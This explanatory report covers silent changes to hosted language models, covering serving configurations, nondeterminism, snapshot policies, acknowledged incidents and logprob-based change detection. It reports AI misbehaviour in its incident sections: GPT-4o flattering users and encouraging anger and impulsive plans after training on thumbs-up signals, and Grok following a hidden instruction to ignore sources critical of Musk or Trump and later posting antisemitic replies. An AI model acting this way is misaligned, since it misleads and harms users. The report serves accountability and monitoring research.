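# Silent updates to deployed AI models and verifiable records of versions and outputs

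## What can change behind a model's name?

Most people who use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, don't have a copy of it. They use it over the internet, while it runs on computers controlled by a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They usually know little about the model besides its name. The company can replace the model, or change the instructions, settings and software around it, without changing the name.

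People rely on the name anyway. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers who don't want their applications to break, researchers who want to repeat their experiments, and regulators who assess a model once and then assume that the API (the interface that other programs use to send requests to the model) will keep serving the same one.

A hosted model's *serving configuration* is everything that determines its output. A *silent change* is a change to this configuration that users are not told about when it takes effect. Two kinds of record could help with silent changes. A *version record* is a dated entry showing which configuration was live. An *output record* links one answer to the configuration that produced it. A version record alone may not show which configuration produced a given answer, because a company can run several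 models and settings at once under one name.

### One request, from question to reply

When someone asks a chatbot what dose of a painkiller is safe, the question may first go to a router, a program that picks which model will answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 in ChatGPT as "a single auto-switching system". The routing rules can change too. OpenAI used to send messages that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, but in October 2025 it began sending many of those messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant. Usage limits can also cause a switch. Since March 2026, paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking get the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The painkiller question could therefore go to a weaker model and get a worse answer, even though neither model has changed.

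The provider then puts a *system prompt*, instructions that the user usually does not see, in front of the question. Adding one line that asks for short answers might make the model leave out a warning about kidney disease. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, in a change titled "Personality System Prompt Update". A safety filter, often a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and disallowed, may also check both the question and the answer. If the provider makes the filter stricter, the same question can produce a refusal.

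Next the text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), enters the model itself. The model's *weights* are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. They determine how likely each possible next token is. Further training changes the weights, and Chauvin and colleagues note that training on one subject can alter answers on others. The provider can also store each weight with fewer digits, a technique called quantization, to save memory and money. This rounds every weight slightly, which can change the model's answer when two possible answers were almost equally likely.

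The practical effect of these changes varies a lot. Schmalbach's *How Model Updates Break LLM Reproducibility* describes DriftBench, a 2026 study that compared 236,985 prompt-response pairs across 105 combinations of model, chip, software framework and numerical precision. Changes in hardware and precision shifted the outputs systematically. In one production case, an upgrade flipped 23.85% of the labels that marked content as safe or unsafe. The study classed that upgrade as high-drift, so the figure is a poor guide to typical upgrades.

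Many current models also generate intermediate working before they answer, and the *reasoning effort* setting governs how much. Developers using OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* can choose among five levels, from low to max. In ChatGPT, OpenAI sets the defaults and adjusts them periodically to balance quality and speed. With less working, the model might skip the step in the painkiller answer that converts body weight into a dose.

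The context window is the largest amount of text that the model can process at once, about a million tokens for GPT-6 Astra. When a conversation outgrows it, the software has to drop or condense earlier messages, so the answer may no longer take into account, for example, an allergy the user mentioned in one of them. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI made this condensing ("compaction") run in the background by default in its Agents API, which developers use to build systems that act over many steps.

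A *sampling rule* then picks each token of the reply from the probabilities the model computes. Developers have long been able to adjust this rule through the settings temperature, top_p and top_k. In July 2026 Google deprecated all three in its Gemini API, which leaves more of the choice to Google. A new version of the inference software, the code that carries out the model's arithmetic on the chips, can also do the same sums in a different order and get very slightly different results.

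Finally, the product around the model can change, including its web search, stored memories of earlier chats, file tools and formatting. If the search tool returns a different page about painkillers, the answer may change too. Developers who call the model through the API bypass much of this, so ChatGPT users can't infer much from a company's promise about its API.

### Why the same request can get two answers anyway

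None of these parts has to change for two identical requests to get different replies. One cause is deliberate. For each possible next token *i* the model computes a score *zᵢ*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, where *T* is the temperature:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If a model has only two possible next tokens, "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 1, the probability of "Yes" at temperature T = 1 is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that probability to 88%, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers it to 62%. At T = 1, two people who send the same request will get different answers about 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27).

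Now suppose the provider retrains the model slightly and the score for "No" rises from 1 to 1.2. The probability of "Yes" falls from 73% to 69%, a change that no single reply could reveal.

Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the highest-scoring token, identical requests can get different replies because the scores vary slightly with how the computer rounds. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different sums for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and then 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips that run LLMs keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order of the additions can depend on factors unrelated to the request. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, so one user's scores can depend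 on which other requests are in the batch. The next request may also go to a different chip. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the logarithms of the token probabilities fluctuated around an average.

These differences are usually too small to matter. But if "Yes" scores 2.000 and "No" scores 1.999, a rounding error of 0.002 can reverse them, and every later token then builds on the changed answer. *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a 2026 preprint reported by Schmalbach, tested repeatability in 4,104 experiments on eight models and five API providers. With the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, hosted models reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, against 95.6% for models that ran locally. The test is strict, since one different word can count as a failure. Some of the gap might also come from changes the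 providers made during the experiments, which an outsider can't easily separate from rounding errors.

### What a dated name promises

Providers use two kinds of model name to deal with some of this. A *snapshot* is a name for a model that is meant to stay fixed, and it traditionally includes a date, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07. An *alias*, such as gemini-flash-latest, is a name that the provider may point at a newer model at any time. The three large companies make rather different promises about snapshots and aliases.

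Anthropic makes the most exact promise. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update "the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". But the form of a Claude name no longer shows whether it is fixed. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, is itself a snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version of that model. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, according to *Models overview*.

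The word "configuration" has a narrow meaning in that promise. Anthropic can still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which are all part of the serving configuration. It acknowledges that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior, and it tells customers who notice a difference under a previously stable name that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

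OpenAI describes snapshots as locking in one version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". This sounds broader than Anthropic's wording, but OpenAI does not say there whether it covers safety filters or inference software. In September 2026, OpenAI's list of snapshots and aliases for GPT-6 Astra contained only one name, without a date, so customers could not choose a dated version. OpenAI's *API Overview* advises developers to pin a version and run their own tests. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, made a firmer statement, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), that OpenAI would release any changed model under a new API name, with chatgpt-4o-latest as an explicit exception.

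In ChatGPT, names are looser. In May 2026 OpenAI changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant, and the product was still GPT-5.5 Instant afterwards.

Google promises the least, writing in its July 2026 list of Gemini models that stable models "usually don't change". It swaps the model behind a "latest" alias with each new release and gives two weeks' notice by email.

When a model retires, the company may redirect its name to a different model. Google released gemini-3.7-flash as a generally available model on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began sending every request for that name to gemini-3.8-flash. On December 1, it made a bigger change by redirecting requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash, a model from its faster and cheaper Flash line, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. Google had announced this a month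 ahead, but the name of one stable model still became, in effect, an alias for another. On Google's cloud platform, a retired name typically returned an error instead, at least as of May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. An error is less convenient, but the customer finds out about the change. Schmalbach advises storing both the model name in the request and the one returned with the reply, which would expose a reroute if the company reports the second name accurately.

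OpenAI shuts down its old snapshots, so using one usually keeps a model fixed only until the shutdown date. The model gpt-5-2025-08-07 stops accepting ordinary requests on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI's schedule, however, gives the dated GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots three months' notice. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by buying dedicated capacity.

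### Degrees of silence

Complaints about silent changes are often about different things. In the simplest case, the provider never discloses the change. Chauvin and colleagues raise the possibility that some providers quietly serve quantized copies to save money or switch to lighter models at busy times. An outsider would have to infer such a change from the outputs.

Other changes become public only later. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI unintentionally lowered the Extended thinking setting of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. It restored the setting on February 4 and explained the change in a release note of that date. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen Extended got less computation than before.

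A provider can also disclose a change on time, but only in a long technical document that few users open. The new compaction default in OpenAI's Agents API took up a few lines of a developer changelog. Developers who follow the changelog would have seen it, but the people using their applications probably would not.

Providers announce some changes in general terms but do not show them in individual replies. OpenAI has said that it reroutes some sensitive conversations and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active when they ask, but a user who does not suspect a switch has little reason to ask. This user needs an output record, since a better changelog would not help much. A reliable version record would solve most of the problem when a provider hides a change, reports it late or makes the notice hard to find.

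### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Either kind of record is more useful if the provider cannot secretly rewrite it, and the proposals for preventing this use three tools from cryptography. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data with a public formula. Changing a single weight in a model file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one.

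A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed the message and that the message has not changed since.

A *commitment* is a published value that binds its author to data that stay hidden for now. A company could hash its weights together with a secret random number and publish the result today. An inspector given the weights and the number next year could recompute the hash and confirm that the company had not swapped the weights. The inspector would still not know whether those weights had produced any particular answer.

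## Which unannounced changes have companies acknowledged?

Most of what outsiders know for certain about silent changes comes from the companies themselves, usually in explanations published after customers complained. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have each acknowledged at least one such change. In most cases, the company changed something around the model and left the weights the same.

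### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. It sends a Claude model the user's request and parts of the code, carries out the edits and commands the model returns, and repeats this until the task is finished. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had gotten worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

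On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On high, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and it used up people's allowances faster. In the company's tests, medium was much quicker and slightly less capable on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup notice and a selector to make the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. The company restored high as the default on April 7.

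This change was only partly silent. A dialog in the product explained the new default, and anyone could type /effort to go back. But people who clicked past the dialog or forgot about it got somewhat weaker answers for five weeks, while the product still showed the name Opus 4.6.

The next change was meant to save money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Processing all this text again is expensive, so Anthropic caches the processed version and deletes it after a period of inactivity. If a user returned after more than an hour, the cache would already be gone, so Anthropic's engineers decided that the software could drop the old reasoning once at that point and send a shorter request.

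Anthropic shipped this change on March 26 with a bug. After one long break, the software dropped the old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose a programmer comes back from a long lunch and asks Claude to finish reorganizing some code. The conversation still shows that Claude renamed a function that morning, but not why, so Claude might change the name back. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software dropped the current turn's reasoning too. The change was meant to make sessions cheaper, but the shortened requests kept missing the cache, which made sessions more expensive. Anthropic believes this is why some users saw their allowances drain faster.

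The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. When they later ran their code-review tool on the faulty code, it found the bug with Opus 4.7 and enough of the surrounding code, but not with Opus 4.6.

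On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor. To shorten its output, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

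A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model passes about 70% of 200 test tasks, two independent runs will typically differ by four or five percentage points by chance alone. One bad result among many evaluations could also be due to chance, though that is less likely when two models show the same drop.

Each change affected different people at different times, so their complaints differed. On April 5, a user who kept the default settings and worked in short sessions would have been affected only by the lower effort. A user who had set the effort to high but often left sessions idle for an hour or two would have been affected only by the caching bug. From April 10 to April 16, none of the three changes affected people with up-to-date software. The word limit then arrived at the same time as a new model, so users could easily have blamed the model by mistake.

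Anthropic started investigating the reports in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Some employees had been using a version built for testing new features, and the company has since promised that more staff will use the exact version that customers use.

The changes did not affect the API. A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API every day that spring would have correctly found nothing wrong with the model, but would have missed the problems in the product people were complaining about. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, and the Claude Agent SDK, which developers use to build their own agents.

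The company wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models," but it deliberately lowered the default effort, knowing from its own tests that this would reduce quality somewhat. That counts as degrading the model if "model" means the product people pay for, but not if it means only the weights.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a hidden number

OpenAI faced a similar complaint in July 2026 about GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in its programming agent, Codex. Willison (2026) quotes a July 12 post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, announcing changes that would make Sol "more efficient across the board", so that each task would use less of a customer's allowance. Sottiaux said OpenAI would quantify the effect later. In the same post he temporarily lifted a five-hour usage limit for paying customers, so he was presenting the change as good news.

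"Efficient" could mean that OpenAI had found a way to do the same computation with fewer resources, which would leave the answers mostly unchanged, or that the model was doing less reasoning per answer. Sottiaux's post did not mention reasoning settings.

That month, users found that a hidden value connected with Sol's reasoning had fallen from 960 to 128. OpenAI's Codex lead reportedly replied that experiments had temporarily altered it. If so, OpenAI has confirmed the change and its cause. The new value is 7.5 times smaller, but that doesn't mean the model reasoned 7.5 times less. If the number was an upper limit, for example, many answers may never have come near it. It is also unclear how many users were in the experiments, or whether the experiments were related to the efficiency changes of July 12.

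Still, the users' suspicion was reasonable. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI cautions that scores for older models may differ from those in earlier cards because it is continually iterating on its models. This is a general admission that models change after release, but it doesn't help anyone work out what changed on a particular day.

### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025

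In early August 2025, users began to report poor answers from Claude, a problem that affected Anthropic's API. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. It found three separate bugs.

The longest-lasting bug was in the routing. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests over servers, which sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, and one person could have repeated problems while a colleague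 using the same model had none.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because agents send many requests. If each request carried an independent 0.8% risk, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). This calculation is only illustrative, because sticky routing meant the real requests were not independent, and the risk rose later in the month.

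The misrouting rate also depended on where customers bought access. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%. Someone who checked Sonnet 4 on Vertex AI that August would have learned very little about what Anthropic's direct customers were getting.

The second bug was much easier to see. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

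A subtler bug affected sampling. Before picking a token, Anthropic's software discards very unlikely ones by keeping only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 99%. This requires sorting the tokens, and because the model runs across many chips, the company used a fast approximate method to find the top ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. In the earlier example with 73% for "Yes" and 27% for "No", dropping "Yes" would make the model answer "No" every time.

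Anthropic had been using the faulty method for some time. In December 2024, its engineers wrote a workaround for a related rounding problem that happened to mask this bug too. In late August 2025 (the company gives both August 25 and August 26), they fixed the rounding problem properly and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail on the next try.

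Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on September 4. It undid the change in Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution. Anthropic therefore could not establish exactly which of its models had been faulty, even with full access to its own systems.

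On September 12, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. It marked the incident as resolved on September 17, although the routing fix was still being rolled out to Amazon Bedrock.

Several things slowed the search. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers. And when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to the routing.

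Although the company could not have announced a fault it did not know about, it could have published a dated list of what it deployed, including routine changes. With such a list, outsiders might have noticed that the complaints jumped on the day of the routing change.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with new weights but the same name. The new version was sycophantic, praising poor ideas and encouraging users' anger and impulsive plans. People posted examples over the weekend. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model's personality had become too flattering. That night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

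OpenAI explained the cause in a longer account on May 2. In this type of training, the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes give a reply a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

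Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have supported the testers' concern, and it released the update.

This change was also partly announced. Altman had posted on April 25 that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and improved its intelligence and personality, and the release notes mentioned subtle changes in how it responded. OpenAI later admitted that the notes gave too little detail and that it had not announced the update more actively because it expected the effect to be small. It promised to announce future changes to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not. That promise can't cover accidental changes, such as the lowered Extended thinking setting of January 2026.

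### Three changes to Grok's instructions

The three Grok cases of 2025 all concern the system prompt. In February, users got Grok to reveal its instructions and found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that an employee had added the line without asking anyone because they thought it would help. He said that the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk was not involved.

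On May 14, Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated topics such as baseball. Users noticed within hours. The next day xAI announced that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, bypassing the company's review process. It did not name the person, and outsiders have only xAI's account of how the change came about. The company promised stricter review and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

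The published prompts were of limited use in July. Late on July 7, xAI updated code that prepared the input for Grok's account on X. xAI says the update accidentally restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI says it noticed the problem on the morning of July 8. It turned off the account's replies that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update, and published an explanation and apology on July 12.

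Reporters had first suspected a different line in the published prompt, which encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI deleted that line on July 8 but later blamed the old instructions, which were not in the published prompt. If xAI is right, the published prompt was an incomplete version record, and anyone who relied on it would have suspected the wrong line.

### Retired names

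A model's name sometimes keeps working after the model behind it has been replaced. Google redirected gemini-2.5-pro in this way, and users have reportedly encountered the same thing with GPT-5.1, a Mistral model hosted by Together AI (a company that runs other developers' models), and DeepSeek V4 Pro, where requests now go to V4.1 Flash.

Providers can defend a redirect as a courtesy because it keeps the customer's software working. That also makes the redirect easy to overlook, especially if the person who received the notice has left the company that built the application.

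### Causes and discoverers

The table sorts the cases by main cause. For the time to a fix, it counts from the day the change took effect.

| Change | Main cause | Who raised the alarm | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower default effort | Speed and cost | Users | 34 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: lower hidden value | Experiments, purpose unconfirmed | Users | Unknown |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Bug | Users | 15 days |
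| Claude, 2025: three infrastructure bugs | Bug | Mostly users | 8 to 30 days for the first fixes |
| Grok, July 2025 | Bug | Users and xAI | 16 hours |
| Claude Code: word limit | Behavior tuning | Users felt a decline, Anthropic found the line | 4 days |
| GPT-4o: flattery | Behavior tuning | Users | About 4 days |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | Insider action | Users | Soon after users pointed it out |
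| gemini-2.5-pro redirect | Retirement | Google gave notice | Permanent |

The causes overlap more than the table shows. The bug that lost Claude's reasoning came from an attempt to save money, and the faulty sampling method was used because it was fast. The word limit was also partly about cost, since shorter answers take less computing. A provider that told users only about changes it expected to affect quality would have left out several of these.

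Users flagged nearly all of these problems, but they mostly noticed symptoms. They found a cause, or a good candidate for one, when they could read part of the serving configuration, as with Grok's instructions in February and Sol's hidden number. With Claude, they could tell only that the answers had become worse, and Anthropic took weeks to work out why. Access to the configuration probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because a chatbot praising Hitler is also much easier to notice than a 3% drop on a coding evaluation.

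These cases are weak evidence of how common silent changes are, because each one annoyed enough people for a company to investigate and publish what it found. A change that made answers slightly worse for everyone, or worse only for people who rarely complain, would probably not be among them. Users also often suspect a change when they have only had a run of bad answers. Statistical monitoring can detect some changes too small for any single user to notice.

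## How can an outsider tell that a hosted model has changed?

The basic method is to send a model the same questions at different times and compare the answers. The results are hard to interpret because answers also vary by chance, and a different answer isn't necessarily a worse one. The best-known study of this kind, from 2023, caused much confusion about whether different answers meant worse ones.

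### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the steps and answered "No".

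Chen and colleagues also submitted the models' programs for 50 easy problems to LeetCode, a website that runs code against tests. LeetCode accepted 52% of GPT-4's programs from March and 10% of those from June. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. It answered 97.6% of questions from opinion polls in March and 22.1% in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study did not prove that GPT-4 had gotten worse. The study had seemed to confirm what many users already believed, and some suspected OpenAI of cutting quality to save money, which OpenAI denied. But all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so "yes" was always the correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed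 "composite". In most cases neither version did the divisions. The March version would list the possible divisors and then assert that none of them worked.

GPT-4's drop from 97.6% to 2.4% on a test made only of primes was mostly a change in which answer it guessed. A model that always guesses "prime" gets 100% on such a test and one that always guesses "composite" gets 0%, but both get 50% on an even mix of primes and composites.

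The result for code has a similar explanation. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its programs, and LeetCode can't run a program with those marks in it. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones, so by that measure GPT-4 had become better at programming.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which comes from long and expensive initial training, from its behavior, which a company can change cheaply with further training. They found no evidence in the study that GPT-4 had lost capability.

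Their objection doesn't undermine the finding that the model's behavior changed. Software that ran GPT-4's code unedited would have failed far more often in June than in March, even though the code inside the formatting marks was better. Chance doesn't explain the changes. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% of the answers differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

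The study also shows that an average score can hide changes. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

Chen and colleagues knew in advance that they were comparing different versions because both snapshots had dated names. Catching an unannounced change requires repeated testing, which gets expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

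### One letter and one token

Chauvin and colleagues made monitoring much cheaper by looking at probabilities instead of answers. Along with each token, some providers return *logprobs*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely candidates.

In the earlier example, a slight retraining lowered the probability of "Yes" from 73% to 69%. Someone who could see only the answers would need roughly 2,000 replies from each version to have a good chance of noticing. But the logprob of "Yes" falls from −0.31 to −0.37, and that change is visible in every reply, with some rounding noise.

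Chauvin and colleagues' method, *logprob tracking*, sends the model the letter "x" and requests one token. The choice of prompt hardly matters, because retraining or compressing a model typically alters all its weights, which affects its response to almost any prompt. They tried 16 prompts, and the longest did only about one percentage point better than "x".

The monitor stores the logprobs that come back, usually for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens, and repeats the request several times. It later does the same again and compares the two groups. For each token *i* it computes the average logprob in the first group, *aᵢ*, and in the second, *bᵢ*. If a token is missing from one reply because it didn't make the list, the monitor fills in the lowest logprob on that list. The distance between the groups is the average gap over all *n* tokens:

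S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

In the example, "Yes" moved by 0.06 and "No" by 0.14, so S is 0.10.

Whether 0.10 is large depends on how much the logprobs fluctuate when the model hasn't changed. We can check this with a *permutation test*, which doesn't assume how the fluctuations are distributed. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so shuffling them should often give a distance as large as the real one.

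Suppose a monitor records the logprob of one token four times before and four times after a suspected change:

- before: −0.30, −0.31, −0.32, −0.33
- after: −0.36, −0.37, −0.38, −0.39

The averages are −0.315 and −0.375, so the distance is 0.06. There are 70 ways to divide eight numbers into a "before" group of four and an "after" group of four. Only two give a distance of at least 0.06: the real division and the same division with the groups swapped. Every other division mixes high and low values, and the largest distance among them is 0.045. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a distance at least as large as the real one, which is 2/70, or about 0.029.

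That is also the smallest p-value four samples per side can give. If the model's logprobs had moved by 5 instead of 0.06, the result would still be 2/70. A monitor that wants to keep its false alarms below 1% therefore needs more samples. With ten per side there are 184,756 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001. (In practice the software tries a random selection of divisions instead of all of them.)

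### How small a change the test can catch

To measure how sensitive the test is, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model, each changed by a known amount. Some copies get extra training, from a single step up to 512 steps. Others lose between about a thousandth and all of their weights, or have random noise added. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), which gave them 290 altered models. They mixed their test prompts with other people's real requests so that the logprobs would fluctuate as they do on a busy server.

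Researchers compared logprob tracking with two existing approaches. One, which they call MMLU-ALG, gives the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and checks whether its accuracy on each has changed. The other, Model Equality Testing (MET), compares the text of longer replies to 25 prompts, and is also used to test which model a provider is serving.

| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
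|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a method separates changed models from unchanged ones. An AUC of 0.915 means that a comparison involving an altered copy will score higher than one involving only the original about 91.5% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.5. The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices.

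The advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for logprob tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for MMLU-ALG). But logprob tracking costs over 2,000 times less and was better at detecting some kinds of small changes. It could reliably detect that a model had lost a thousandth of its weights, whereas MMLU-ALG needed a loss of about a sixteenth and MET a loss of half.

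All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, which retrains a model with less computation by adding a small set of new numbers to it. In one test model, one step of LoRA training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training. A change that small may not matter, but companies often use LoRA to adapt models, and enough steps can change behavior a lot.

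### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. An *endpoint* here is one model offered by one provider, so the same Llama model at two companies counts as two endpoints. Most of these providers host open-weight models that other companies developed.

Checking 189 endpoints every hour means running about 4,500 tests a day. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 0.05 would raise more than 200 false alarms a day even if no provider changed anything.

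The researchers therefore used a much stricter rule. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 samples from an endpoint with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if the distance S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. The second condition prevents constant alarms from endpoints whose outputs normally vary a lot.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

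| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
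| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

On average, an endpoint changed a little less than once a year. Many of the providers' rates are based on only one or two events, so their order doesn't mean much. The zero for OpenAI is more informative, because at the average rate its endpoints would have had about six changes. This fits with OpenAI's promise to keep API snapshots stable, though it isn't evidence about ChatGPT.

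Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. People sometimes choose these models because anyone can inspect the weights, but a customer using one through a hosting company can't see which weights the company has loaded or how it has compressed them.

The true number of changes was probably higher than 37, because the rule ignores small ones. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The retraining in the "Yes" and "No" example had an S of only 0.10, so the rule would have missed it. The method was therefore much less sensitive in the field than on TinyChange, because the researchers chose a rule that would avoid false alarms.

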